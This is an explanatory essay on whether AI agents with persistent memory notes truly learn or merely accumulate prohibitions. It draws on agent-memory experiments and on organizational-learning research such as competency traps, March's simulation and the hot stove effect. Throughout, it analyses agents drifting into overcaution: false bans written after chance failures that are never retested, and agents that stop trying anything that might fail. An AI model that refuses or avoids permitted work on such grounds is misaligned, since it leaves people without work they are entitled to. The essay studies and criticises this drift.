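# Do AI agents with persistent memory learn, or only accumulate prohibitions?

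## What an agent's memory stores and what would count as learning

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works toward a goal by taking actions, such as searching files or running code, and using the results to decide what to do next. The model's responses depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In most deployed agents the weights stay fixed after release, so anything the agent retains from one session to the next has to be stored outside them.

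That place is persistent memory, which is anything the agent writes outside the model and can read in a later session. It may be a text file, a database or a folder of programs. The harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools and runs its loop, loads the memory back in. People also write such memory by hand. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Compression Spectrum*, estimate that hundreds of thousands of developers keep rule files, which are text files of standing instructions with names such as CLAUDE.md.

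Some of these notes are prohibitions, such as "leave this folder alone" or "never run that command." Others describe how something works or give a method. The question is whether the notes make the agent better at solving tasks or only more restricted.

### From one session to the next

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes a debugging assistant that works on one codebase for a week. Without memory, it rereads the same documentation every Monday and retries the fix that crashed the build on Friday. With memory, the agent writes a note about the crash on Friday, and the harness stores it. On Monday the harness loads the note at the start of the session, or the agent finds it by searching. Either way, the note enters the model's context, the text that the model reads before it acts. The model has not changed since Friday, but it picks a different action because it is reading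 different text.

Du writes the agent's action at step t as a function of the current input, the agent's goals and what it reads from its memory M<sub>t</sub>. After the step, an update rule turns M<sub>t</sub> into M<sub>t+1</sub>. The weights, θ, have no time index, so experience changes only M.

Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) describe a working version in *Learning on the Job*. They work for The Memory Company, which makes the memory service they tested. Their agent handled 97 banking tasks for simulated customers, under rules that it had to find in some 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent was told only whether the bank's database was in the right final state. It then reviewed the conversation and wrote one rule, in the form "when this situation arises, do this", along with a question that a future agent might ask when it needed the rule. Later searches matched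 mainly against that question. The store excluded anything the agent tried to save during a conversation, which kept out confident mistakes.

An agent that receives only a one-bit verdict after a failure can tell that it failed, but not what it should have done. Tablan and colleagues therefore allowed this agent to record only lessons about what to avoid. A second version of the agent also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure, and could record what to do. Prohibitions can therefore accumulate because the feedback supports little else, even if nobody prefers them.

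With verdicts alone, the success rate was 1.6 times that of an agent that searched the same documents but kept no notes; with corrections, it was 2.6 times. The verdict-only agent also kept notes on what had worked, so its gain can't be attributed to prohibitions alone. Each agent went through the same 97 tasks four times. In the first pass, before any task had repeated, the agents with memory did about as well as the one without. Their memory was still filling at that point, but this result gives little reason to think that notes from one task helped much with another.

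*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of storing verbal lessons. After a failed attempt, its agent wrote a short account of what had gone wrong and read it before trying the same task again. It usually kept only the last one to three accounts. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced stored programs with an agent that played Minecraft. The agent wrote code for each task, saved the code that passed a check, and looked up relevant programs by their descriptions when a new task came.

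### The forms of stored experience

An agent can record the same episode in very different ways. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, a customer-support agent requests a large data export and the request times out.

| Form | What the agent keeps |
|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | The full log of observations, actions and outcome |
| Fact | The export service times out on requests above 1,000 rows |
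| Prohibition | Never request more than 1,000 rows from the export service |
| Strategy note | After a timeout, check the size of the request, cut it to 1,000 rows and retry |
| Stored program | A function that splits any export into batches of 1,000 rows and joins the results |
| Weight update | No text: training on many such episodes changes the model's own parameters |

From here on, "lesson" means any general statement that an agent draws from its trajectories and stores for later, whether as a prohibition, a strategy note or a program. A weight update, by contrast, produces no statement that anyone can read. Developers often make such updates through a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they train while leaving the rest of the model unchanged.

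Zhang and colleagues argue that the written forms differ mainly in how far they compress experience. Compared with a raw trajectory, which is uncompressed, a structured record of what happened is 5 to 20 times shorter, a reusable procedure 50 to 500 times, and a general rule 1,000 times or more. In their example, an agent that has stored 1,000 episodes at about 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of one) has to search 500,000 tokens whenever it makes a decision. The same experience might take up 5,000 tokens as procedures and 500 as rules. The shorter forms apply to more situations but lose more detail. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a conceptual framework that experiments have not yet confirmed, and they do not include weight training in it.

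The framework is useful for thinking about cost, but less useful for telling a good lesson from a bad one, because a compression ratio measures length. "Never use the export service" is shorter than any lesson in the table, but it is wrong. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which curated procedures raised success by 16.2 percentage points while procedures that models wrote for themselves did not raise it at all. The amount of experience behind a lesson also matters. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026) separates notes that criticize a single trajectory from rules that an agent extracts from many similar ones. A prohibition that an agent writes after one failure is based on a single case, even if it is worded as a general rule.

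### Eight approaches, one of which works

Suppose a task allows eight approaches and exactly one succeeds. An agent that forgets everything picks at random each time, succeeds with probability 1/8, and needs 8 attempts on average. An agent that records each failed approach as a prohibition never repeats one. The working approach is equally likely to come up on any attempt from the first to the eighth, so this agent needs (1 + 2 + … + 8)/8 = 4.5 attempts on average. The prohibitions nearly halve the average number of attempts, so they do improve the agent's performance on this task.

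Now suppose that none of the eight approaches works. After trying them all, the agent has a complete and accurate list of prohibitions but no solution. The list has some value because it lets the agent avoid repeating those eight, but it can't supply a ninth, since prohibitions only narrow the choice among approaches the agent already has.

Even on a task that the agent has solved before, a list of failures helps less than a record of the success. An agent that stored the note "approach five works" needs one attempt when it returns to the task. An agent that stored only prohibitions needs 2.75 attempts on average, because it often found the answer early and so ruled out few approaches.

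Suppose the agent brings four prohibitions to a new task, where the working approach is again equally likely to be any of the eight. The right approach is among the four it hasn't forbidden half the time, and the agent then picks it first with probability 1/4. First-attempt success is therefore 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8, the same as for an agent with no memory. If the agent obeys its notes strictly, it is worse off than an agent with no memory, because it can never solve half of its new tasks. If it treats them as advice and tries the forbidden approaches after the others have failed, it needs 4.5 attempts on average, as it would with an empty list.

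The same limit applies to notes that recommend an approach. "Approach five works" is also right about the new task only one time in eight. A note carries over to a new task when it captures something the old and new tasks have in common. Suppose the four approaches failed because each needs an internet connection and the agent's machine has none. They will also fail on the new task, so the working approach must be one of the other four, and the chance of success on the first attempt doubles to 1/4. The agent is still following four prohibitions, but with the reason attached they amount to knowledge about the machine. The reason also limits how long the prohibitions apply, since they lapse once someone connects the machine to the internet.

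This is why learning and accumulating prohibitions do not exclude each other. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), an early framework for describing such agents, quotes a note that a Reflexion agent might store after a failed episode: "there is no dishwasher in kitchen". The note will keep the agent from looking for a dishwasher, but it is also a fact about the kitchen that the agent can use in other plans. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that the same text can serve as a fact or as an instruction, depending on how the agent uses it. The worry in the title is about prohibitions that have neither a correct reason nor a correct condition for when they apply, since a prohibition that has both is knowledge.

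### The dispute over the word "learning"

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, would not count even the best of these notes as learning. They compare the notes to a diary. A person who writes a lesson in a diary has to open it and find the right page to benefit, which they wouldn't need to do if they had absorbed the lesson. They argue that an agent may keep performing better with its notes in hand, but its "context-independent competence" does not change unless experience alters the weights or some other trained part of the system.

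Their case is partly mathematical. Suppose there are 20 concepts, which make 190 pairs, and each task combines two concepts by a rule that was missing from the model's training. If a pair appears in the agent's notes, the agent looks up the answer. Otherwise it has to work out the answer from the examples it retrieves. If it gets half of those right and the target is 90% overall, its notes must cover at least 80% of the pairs, or 152 of them. A model that learns the combining rule in its weights may need far fewer examples, and the gap can widen quickly as concepts are added, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of concepts.

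The argument depends on the word "half". If the model can infer the rule from its notes well enough to get 90% of the new pairs right, the minimum falls to zero and the argument no longer applies. Xu and colleagues accept this, and they also accept that written rules and programs can generalize well while the agent has access to them. They do not report an experiment on a frontier model, with compute held equal, that would show how often the unfavorable case arises. The theorem therefore shows what to measure, but not whether notes fall short in practice.

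The opposing view, that an agent can learn without changing its weights, has a loose version and a strict one. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* gives the loose version: "Learning occurs by writing information to long-term memory", with weight updates as one way of doing so. This seems too broad, since an agent that stored thousands of notes and never read them would count as having learned. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* gives the strict version, in which a changed memory store is not evidence of learning until the agent's later actions improve.

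Psychologists have long had a similar argument over whether learning is a change in behavior or a change inside the organism that underlies behavior. In an interview for the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer defends defining learning as a change in how any system, including a machine, responds to its environment, whatever the mechanism. By that definition, an agent whose notes change its responses would be learning. The drawback is that an agent that has become so cautious that it refuses half its work would count too.

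The two camps largely agree on the facts. Nobody claims that a text file alters the weights, and Xu and colleagues grant that an agent with notes may improve substantially. A more useful question, which tests can address, is what the agent can do after its experience that it could not do before.

### Three tests

One test of learning is whether the agent improves on new instances of familiar tasks. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026), a benchmark of grid puzzles, calls this the seen test. The agent gets a new grid that uses a rule it has met before, so a saved answer is useless, but a saved rule or a working program will help.

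A harder test is whether the agent improves on tasks it has never seen. In the held-out test of Lenton and colleagues, the puzzles follow rules that the agent has not encountered before. An agent that improves on them must have picked up something that applies across puzzles, such as a better way of looking for rules. Both tests need a baseline, and the natural one is a reset run, in which the same agent does the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one. An agent with notes reads more text than a reset agent and may do more computation, so *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends holding those equal as well.

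The remaining test is to remove the notes and measure how the agent's performance changes. An agent with fixed weights is certain in advance to lose whatever it gained from the notes, whereas a weight update would survive the deletion of every file. Removal therefore cannot settle what counts as learning. It does show how much the notes contributed, and if the agent improves without them, it can show that they were doing harm.

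Wang and colleagues ran an early combination of these tests on Voyager. They placed the agent in a new Minecraft world and gave it four tasks it had never attempted, three times each, with and without its library of programs. With the library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts and needed about 18 to 21 rounds of prompting, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 of 12 but needed 26 to 36 rounds. In this small sample, the stored programs mostly made the agent faster at tasks the model could already solve without them.

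## What research on organizations says about learning by rules

Organizations had the problem of persistent memory long before AI agents did. Employees leave, so a firm has to keep what they learned somewhere other than in their heads, and it keeps much of it as rules. Management scholars have studied this since at least the 1960s, and their theories describe several ways that accumulating rules can make an organization less capable. There is field data on some of these claims.

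*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reviews the early research and describes organizations as learning by turning inferences from their history into routines. These routines include rules, procedures, strategies and technologies, as well as the beliefs behind them. People who join later receive "the lessons, but not the history". A new clerk may know that large purchases need two signatures without knowing about the fraud that led to the rule. Similarly, an agent that reads "never request more than 1,000 rows" may not know what led to that rule.

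Organizations also compare outcomes with a target, and they distinguish more sharply between success and failure than between degrees of either. The banking agent that received only a pass-or-fail verdict is an extreme case of this.

Levitt and March define learning as a process, which leaves open whether it improves anything. Some of the best evidence that it often does comes from factories. In aircraft production in the 1930s and during the Second World War, the labor cost of the nth airframe roughly followed C<sub>n</sub> = C<sub>1</sub>n<sup>−a</sup>, where C<sub>1</sub> is the cost of the first airframe and a is a constant. If a is 0.32, each doubling of total output cuts the cost by about a fifth. Similar curves fit many other products, though the rate varies widely. Most studies also found that the organization's total output mattered more than individual workers' experience. Some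 of the learning therefore seems to be held by the organization, which gives some support to the idea that stored routines can preserve competence.

### Changing the action or changing the goal

The best-known distinction in this field is between single-loop and double-loop learning, from the organizational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön. *What Is An Organization That It May Learn?* defines single-loop learning as a change in strategies, or in the assumptions underlying them, that leaves the organization's values unchanged. For example, inspectors report a defective product to the engineers, who change the production method but keep the same standard of quality. Double-loop learning changes the values too. Argyris and Schön take the idea from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby and illustrate it with a thermostat. Opening a valve to keep a room at its set temperature is like single-loop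 learning, and changing the setting is like double-loop learning. Assumptions can change in either case, so revising an assumption does not by itself make learning double-loop.

Their main example is a chemical firm that sets up a research division because it wants to grow. The division invents technologies that don't fit the business. To profit from them, the firm would have to sell consumer products as well as intermediate materials, with new marketing and much shorter product lives. But its managers also value predictability. The better the research division performs, the less predictable the firm becomes, so more efficiency can't solve the problem.

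The chief executive might overrule the old guard. Argyris and Schön don't count that as learning, because neither side understands the conflict any better afterward. The managers might also find a kind of research that serves the existing business, which would be a single-loop solution to what had looked like a double-loop problem. Or they might ask why they want growth at that rate and which kinds of predictability they need, and revise their norms accordingly. That would be double-loop learning, which seems to be rare. Argyris wrote in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1977) that "the overwhelming amount of learning done in an organization is single loop".

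Whether a lesson is single-loop or double-loop depends on whether it changes the agent's goal, not on whether it is a prohibition or a strategy. The prohibition "never request more than 1,000 rows" and the strategy "split the export into batches" are both single-loop, because both serve the goal of completing the export. A note that customers rarely need the whole table, and that the agent should stop aiming for complete exports, would be double-loop, and it could easily be written as a prohibition. Double-loop learning isn't always better. Argyris and Schön say that the new values may turn out to be undesirable, and the people who run an agent may not want it to revise its own goals at all.

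### Competency traps and superstitious learning

Organizations get better at what they do often. Levitt and March point out that this makes it hard to compare an old method with a new one, because the results reflect practice as well as the quality of the method. Suppose an office writes a report in 60 minutes with software it has used for years. With a newer program, the first report takes 90 minutes, but reports would take 40 after some practice. If the office judges by the first report, it goes back to the old program, and more practice with that program makes switching even harder. Levitt and March call this a competency trap. Their examples include the standard typewriter keyboard and the gasoline engine. The trap is less likely to hold when the new method is far better, and more likely when an organization is quick to choose among methods but slow to improve at a new one.

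Competency traps result from success, so they are more likely to arise from strategy notes than from prohibitions. An agent that has stored "approach five works" has little reason to try approach seven, even if approach seven takes half the time. Its behavior narrows even though its memory contains no prohibitions.

Levitt and March use the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel strongly that they are learning but are wrong about how their actions affect outcomes. It is common when outcomes hardly depend on what anyone does. In very good times almost any routine succeeds, so an organization becomes attached to whatever it happened to do first. It keeps switching routines in very bad times because none of them succeed.

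An agent can easily draw false rules from real failures. If a server outage makes all eight approaches to a task fail, an agent that writes a prohibition after each failure will record eight false rules. The usual advice to trust lessons that come from experience doesn't help here, because all eight rules come from experience.

More careful record-keeping would not remove these errors, because some of the difficulty lies in experience itself. Rare, serious events provide too few cases to learn from. Once routines are settled, organizations stop running the experiments that would show whether the routines are any good. Causes are hard to separate, partly because other organizations are learning at the same time. Levitt and March therefore advise against the common habit of making many small changes in quick succession. Each change alters the situation before anyone has seen enough of it to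 judge, so organizations tend to drift. An agent that rewrites its notes after every task is also making frequent changes before it has enough experience to judge them.

Levitt and March also note that people recall recent and frequently used routines most easily and forget others, and that someone who has forgotten a rule occasionally tries something different. Computers make retrieval more reliable, which Levitt and March call "a mixed blessing" because it removes these accidental experiments. A harness that loads the same rule file at the start of every session makes retrieval about as reliable as it can be.

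### Exploration and exploitation

March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, distinguishes exploitation, which means refining and using what one already knows, from exploration, which means searching and experimenting. Both require the same limited time and money, but exploitation brings results sooner and more reliably. An organization that follows its own feedback therefore tends to shift toward exploitation, even where more exploration would produce better results in the long run.

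March built a simulation to show how this can happen through rules. Reality consists of 30 facts, each randomly set to +1 or −1. Fifty people start with a random belief about each fact, either +1, −1 or 0 (no opinion), so on average they know nothing. The organization has a "code", its official set of beliefs, which starts at 0 on everything.

In every period, a person who doesn't share one of the code's opinions adopts it with probability p<sub>1</sub>, which measures how fast people learn from the code. The code also learns from people, but only from those who match reality on more facts than the code does. If most of this group disagrees with the code about a fact, the code's opinion changes with probability 1 − (1 − p<sub>2</sub>)<sup>k</sup>, where p<sub>2</sub> measures how fast the code learns and k is the number in the group who disagree minus the number who agree. If p<sub>2</sub>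 is 0.5 and seven people disagree while four agree, k is 3 and the probability of change is 0.875. March ran each setting 80 times.

In every run, the people and the code ended up with identical beliefs, some of them false, and after that nothing changed. The faster people learned from the code, the sooner this happened and the less everyone knew at the end. The organization learned most when the code learned quickly from people who were slow to learn from it. The code can only learn from people who disagree with it, and fast learners stop disagreeing before they have passed on what they know. A mix of fast learners (p<sub>1</sub> = 0.9) and slow ones (p<sub>1</sub> = 0.1) also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. Before beliefs converged, the fast learners benefited from the slow ones, but the slow ones didn't benefit from the fast ones, so individuals have little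 reason to choose to learn slowly.

March then let reality change, with each fact flipping with probability 0.02 per period. Without staff turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then fell to chance, because once everyone agreed, nothing was left to correct it. When each person had a 10% chance per period of being replaced by a newcomer with random beliefs, the code stayed moderately accurate indefinitely. The newcomers knew less than the people they replaced, and they helped only because their beliefs were different.

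At this rate of change, a belief that is true today and that nobody revises will be true after t periods with probability (1 + 0.96<sup>t</sup>)/2. That is 72% after 20 periods and 56% after 50, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The same calculation applies to a note in an agent's memory if the facts it describes change that often.

The simulation's results depend heavily on the assumption that neither the people nor the code ever observes reality. All the knowledge in the system comes from initial beliefs that happened to be right, so a loss of diversity is bound to hurt learning. An organization that can test its beliefs directly has another way to improve.

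In the same paper, March considered how learning affects the spread of an organization's results. Knowledge often makes results more reliable as well as better on average. In his model, only the average matters against a single rival. When there are many rivals, an organization with erratic results is more likely to finish first, and as their number grows without limit, the average stops mattering. Prohibitions probably make an agent more reliable in this sense, by removing some of its worst results and perhaps a few of its best. That is worthwhile for an agent that handles bank accounts, but less so when a developer runs a hundred attempts at a hard problem and keeps only the best.

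### The hot stove effect

Mark Twain wrote of a cat that sits on a hot stove lid and never does so again, but never sits on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001) named the "hot stove effect" after this story in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They explored whether learning from experience can by itself explain why people and organizations often seem averse to risk and resistant to change, which observers usually attribute to character or culture.

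Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option that pays 0 and a risky one that pays +3 or −2 with equal chance. The risky option earns 0.5 per try on average, or about 50 over 100 tries. If the agent bans the risky option after its first loss, the chance that it is still using it after five tries is 1 in 32, because all five must be wins. On average it gets one win before that loss, so it earns 3 − 2 = 1 from the risky option and 0 from the safe one after that.

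The effect on beliefs is just as lopsided. Suppose a thousand agents try the option and each keeps a running average of its results. After one try, about 500 agents estimate its value at 3 and about 500 at −2. Each estimate is off by 2.5, but the errors cancel, so the average matches the option's true value of 0.5. The agents that lost stop trying, so their estimates stay at −2. The agents that won keep trying until their first loss, which lowers their estimates to 1.07 on average. The average across all the agents therefore ends up at about −0.47, even though every agent recorded its results correctly.

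Denrell, in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, argues that learners who pursue what looks good and avoid what looks bad will correct their overestimates but not their underestimates. An agent that follows its notes will test a mistaken recommendation but not a mistaken prohibition, because it never tries the forbidden approach.

Softer rules only partly solve the problem. If the agent in the example bans the option only after two losses in a row, it has a 13 in 32 chance of still using the option after five tries, but it eventually bans it, after six tries on average instead of two. Denrell also proves that the bias persists when learners just choose an option less often after bad results. Even among learners who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing new evidence, most underestimate an uncertain option. Putting an expiry date on the ban addresses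 the problem more directly, because the agent can then test the option again.

But the effect requires an agent to learn only from its own choices. An agent that can read other agents' logs, or try the forbidden action in a test environment, can discover that the ban was a mistake. Even a biased belief may support a sensible policy. If the bad outcome is the loss of a customer's database instead of −2, no plausible run of small gains justifies another try.

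### Whether rules breed more rules

*Limits to bureaucratic growth* (Schulz, 1998) examined records of rule production over time at a large American research university and found that the more rules the university had, the more slowly it produced new ones. This contradicts an old worry about bureaucracies, that rules multiply by themselves because each one creates exceptions and disputes that call for further rules.

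He argues that rule-making slows because learning slows. As rules accumulate, an organization has a ready-made response to more of the situations it meets. Fewer experiences seem new, so it learns less and has less reason to write rules.

In *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), James March, Martin Schulz and Xueguang Zhou studied the written rules of Stanford University. According to Dobbin's (2001) review, they coded when the university adopted, revised and revoked each formal administrative and academic rule. The records run from 1891 to 1987. Vakkuri (2002), in a Finnish review of the book, reports that new rules outnumbered abolished ones. The number of rules therefore grew, but not exponentially.

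Much of the growth in administrative rules was a response to problems. Stanford wrote new rules when public funding fell, outside regulation increased or it founded new departments. Changing one rule tended to prompt changes in related rules, while making rules in one area drew attention away from others. New rules changed often at first, then settled as people learned to use them or, as Dobbin notes, to subvert them. Some never settled, since a rule that had been revised many times was more likely to be revised again.

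These studies are weaker evidence about organizations in general than a century of data might suggest. Schulz worked on both, and each covers a single university. The book leaves out unwritten rules, which Vakkuri thinks often matter more. Dobbin adds that some of the patterns may come from the growing legalism of twentieth-century America rather than from learning.

Still, the results suggest that a developer can't judge how well an agent has learned its job by how few new prohibitions it writes. An agent that writes fifty in its first week and two in its tenth may have mastered the job, or it may have stopped trying anything that could fail.

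### Rockets, surgeons and learning from failure

Most prohibitions begin with a failure, so it matters whether organizations learn from failures. Space launches offer unusually clear cases. In early 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke apart, killing its seven crew members. A piece of foam insulation had come loose during launch. Foam had also come loose during a launch of the shuttle Atlantis the year before, but that mission succeeded and NASA investigated only briefly. After Columbia, investigators went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

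Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, examined whether this pattern holds more widely. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analyzed more than 4,600 orbital launches from nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained an estimated 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. Madsen and Desai found little significant learning from success, though they allowed that it may occur in other settings, according to University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

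Unlike Atlantis, Columbia led to months of investigation, which produced the recommendations. These figures seem to favor an agent that records its failures, but they may not apply to one that writes "never do this again" after a failed task without investigating what went wrong.

Many studies in this area also have a serious statistical problem. They estimate the chance of failure from running totals of an organization's past successes and failures, and *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows that this method can find learning in random data. If a long series of attempts is cut after each failure, then within each piece the number of past failures stays constant, the number of past successes rises, and the only failure comes at the end. A regression (a statistical fit of outcomes to possible causes) therefore associates more past successes with more failure. Since random data have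 no overall trend, the regression has to offset this by associating more past failures with less failure, which looks like learning from failure. The usual significance tests are also unreliable here, because a running total behaves like a random walk. In the paper's simulations, they gave false positives about half the time instead of the intended 5%.

The paper also analyzes 111,719 American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011. With the usual method, hospitals appeared to learn from patients who died within a day of surgery, but random data gave an apparent effect about twice as large. A simpler comparison looked only at whether the previous patient had died. After such a death, the next patient's risk of dying within a day was 0.74 percentage points higher, on a base of about 1.2%. The estimate is imprecise and concerns whole transplant centers instead of individual surgeons, but it gives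 no sign of learning.

*The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists Madsen and Desai among the studies that used the usual method. It does not claim to refute them, because their controls may have reduced the bias, but the launch results are still much less secure than they look. The paper also discusses a study of heart surgeons by Staats and Gino (2013), which found that surgeons did better after their own past successes and worse after their own past failures. The statistical bias would favor the opposite result, so it doesn't readily explain this one.

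Fieldwork by Amy Edmondson, a management scholar whom the same paper quotes, gives another reason for doubt. She asked executives how many failures in their organizations truly deserved blame, and they usually said 2% to 5%. When she asked how many were treated as blameworthy, they said 70% to 90%. Staff who expect blame hide their failures, so the organization doesn't learn from them. An agent has no career to protect, so in this respect it may learn from failure more easily than a hospital can.

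Launch records are also inconclusive. Todd, Feast and colleagues (2024) report in *Analysis of the Causes and Consequences of Launch Failures* that more than 5% of orbital launches still fail and that the rate has not improved significantly in fifty years. But The Aerospace Corporation, a research organization, studied over 800 American and European launches and found that a family of rockets becomes more reliable with experience. Both can be true if engineers remove the faults of one design and then meet new faults in the next. An agent with the same pattern would improve on the seen test but only a little on the held-out test.

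The pace of work may matter too. *Take Your Time?*, which uses the launch record from 1957 to 2017, finds that organizations generally learn more when they launch in quick succession, but that a slower pace works better after a recent failure or when activities are novel or complex. This fits the idea that organizations need to study a failure before they can learn from it, and it counts against writing a permanent rule within seconds of a failure.

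### Rules as limits and rules as support

Research on workplace safety deals with prohibitions most directly, since that is what many safety rules are. Hale and Borys (2013), in *Working to rule, or working safely?*, reviewed studies of safety rules from 1986 onward and found two views of what rules are for. In the first, experts design a complete, fixed set of limits for workers to obey, and any violation is bad behavior to suppress. In the second, rules are local, changeable products of workers' own expertise, and competence is largely the ability to adapt them to circumstances no rule-writer could foresee.

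A rule might require technicians to cut the power before opening a panel, but some faults appear only while the power is on. Under the view of rules as limits, a technician who faces such a fault stops. Under the other view, a skilled technician knows that the rule exists to prevent electric shock and looks for another way to prevent it, perhaps with insulated tools and a second person standing by. An unskilled technician who reasons the same way may die, which is why the first view persists. Hale and Borys draw on both views in a framework centered on monitoring and adapting rules.

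Their review compares ways of managing rules but does not measure which one makes workers more competent. It does suggest that a prohibition can support judgment only if its purpose is known. The technician can adapt the rule because they know what it is for, while a worker or an agent without that knowledge can only obey the rule or break it.

### What carries over to AI agents

The theory makes predictions that are easier to test on agents than on firms. For example, false prohibitions should outlast false recommendations. A developer could plant equal numbers of both in an agent's memory and count how many of each remain after a hundred tasks. Recommendations that fail outright should disappear soonest. Those that work but are inferior should last much longer, because in a competency trap no failure prompts a correction.

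March's simulation suggests a second prediction, that in a changing environment, notes nobody revises should help at first and then lose their value, even if every one was true when the agent wrote it. The launch and hospital studies suggest a third, less firmly, that the value of a failure note should depend on how well the agent diagnosed the failure. A note that records only a verdict should teach the agent little. Experiments on agents can test this without the statistical problems that running totals cause, because the experimenter decides which notes each agent receives.

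The analogy fails for tacit knowledge, which people use without writing it down. Levitt and March note that organizations built on craft rely heavily on it. A surgeon whose hospital loses its manuals can still operate. An agent with fixed weights also has much unwritten skill, but all of it comes from training. The agent keeps only what is in its memory from its months on the job. A missing or misleading note can therefore do more harm to an agent than to an experienced employee, who would notice that the rule doesn't fit.

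Employees can also contest a rule. Someone may remember why the firm adopted it and point out that the reason no longer applies. Levitt and March describe groups inside organizations that preserve their own versions of events, which can become influential when the leadership changes. An agent starting a session has no colleague who remembers why a prohibition was written, so it can question the prohibition only if the note gives a reason, the agent can look up the original trajectory, or something in the current task contradicts the note.

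In March's terms, such an agent resembles an organization that replaces its entire staff every morning and has the newcomers accept the organizational code at once. In his model, some turnover helps because newcomers bring different beliefs, but each new session of the agent runs the same language model with the same weights. Random variation in the language model's output adds a little diversity. Switching to a newer one adds more, but the new model inherits its predecessor's notes, some of which may forbid things the predecessor couldn't do but the new model can.

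However, agents have advantages that organizations lack. Unlike the people in March's simulation, they act on the world and see the results. Their harness can store every trajectory in full, so the history behind a lesson need not be lost. A developer can also run the same agent on the same task many times, with and without a prohibition, and compare the results. Levitt and March complain that ordinary life makes for poor experiments. NASA, for example, could not launch Columbia again under a different rule about foam.

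## Experiments that compare lessons from failure with lessons from success

A failed action often produces an error message that identifies it. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Allard, Teinturier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that tried to email dinner guests by passing their names to a tool that accepts only addresses. The tool returned an error, and the agent wrote a note about that call. When an agent instead completes a task in ten steps, its success shows that the steps together were enough, but not which of them mattered.

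The robot agent in *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) had this problem. It could learn from seven successful attempts to place a pen in a holder. In four of them, the success signal came during a late adjustment, when the pen already seemed to be standing in the holder. The agent noted that a small late adjustment can come before success "without proving its exact mechanism", but it recommended such adjustments anyway and succeeded in only 5 of 20 tests. On a nut-tightening task, it moved mostly to stored coordinates in all 14 successes and all 6 failures, so something other than the coordinates must have determined the outcome.

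Failures can mislead an agent too. The email was one part of a four-part request, and the agent sent it after looking up the addresses. It still blamed the first call for the failure of the whole task. The cause may have been in another part, such as rescheduling the dinner. An agent can easily turn an error message into a prohibition, but the prohibition may be wrong.

### How the prompt shapes the notes

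Agents write their notes in response to a prompt, so developers partly decide how many of the notes will be prohibitions. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) have a model attempt each task several times and then write lessons from all the attempts together. They instruct it to trust successful attempts over failed ones when they conflict. If every attempt failed, the model may write only pitfalls or checks, and must write at least one. Before a new task, a second prompt has the model condense the relevant notes and turn any lessons from failures into warnings.

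On hard tasks, these rules produce mostly cautions. A question yields only cautions when all three attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)<sup>3</sup> if each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. Running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the system correctly answered about 77% of a set of philosophy questions, so about 1% of them would yield only cautions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it correctly answered about 13% of the questions, so about 66% would yield only cautions. The real shares are probably higher, because attempts at the same question tend to fail together.

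The rule is reasonable, since a model that has failed three times has no working method to record. But it means the share of prohibitions in an agent's memory partly reflects how hard its tasks were. Xu and colleagues' system did better on average than six alternatives, but they did not test this rule separately.

Allard and colleagues use a different prompt. After a failure, the agent has to find the "breakpoint" where things went wrong and write a rule that prevents that kind of error. After a success, it has to find the "winning move". Both kinds of note need a trigger and an action, so the email failure became a strategy note: look up each name in the contacts, check that the result is a valid address, and then send. Most of the experiments below compare notes by their source, so a result that favors lessons from failure does not necessarily favor prohibitions.

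Developers also choose how long such notes last. The agent in *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) can build avoidance rules from several failures and a contrasting success, but it discards them after one task.

### An instruction to record only failures

In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study of agent memory that included a test of the most restrictive kind of prompt. According to *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), an account of the study by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, Claude answered a series of questions from the CL-Bench benchmark by querying a database. After answering each one, it saw the correct answer and could write a note. Every question began in a new session, so only the notes carried over.

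Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 both improved clearly when Anthropic told them only that they had a memory folder. Anthropic then added specific instructions, one at a time, and measured how much of the gain remained. Both models lost most of the gain when told to record only failures. The account gives no exact figures.

The notes that Opus 5 wrote under the general instruction suggest why. Most entries contained a rule and how the model knew it was right, along with answers to earlier questions and warnings about pitfalls. An agent that may record only failures keeps the warnings but loses the rules it has confirmed by getting answers right. This explanation is an inference, because the failures-only instruction also took away the model's discretion, and Anthropic concluded that its stronger models do better when they decide what to record. In this test, the instruction kept the agent from learning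 most of what it otherwise would have, and a developer who wants a careful agent might easily write one like it.

### Notes from failures and notes from successes

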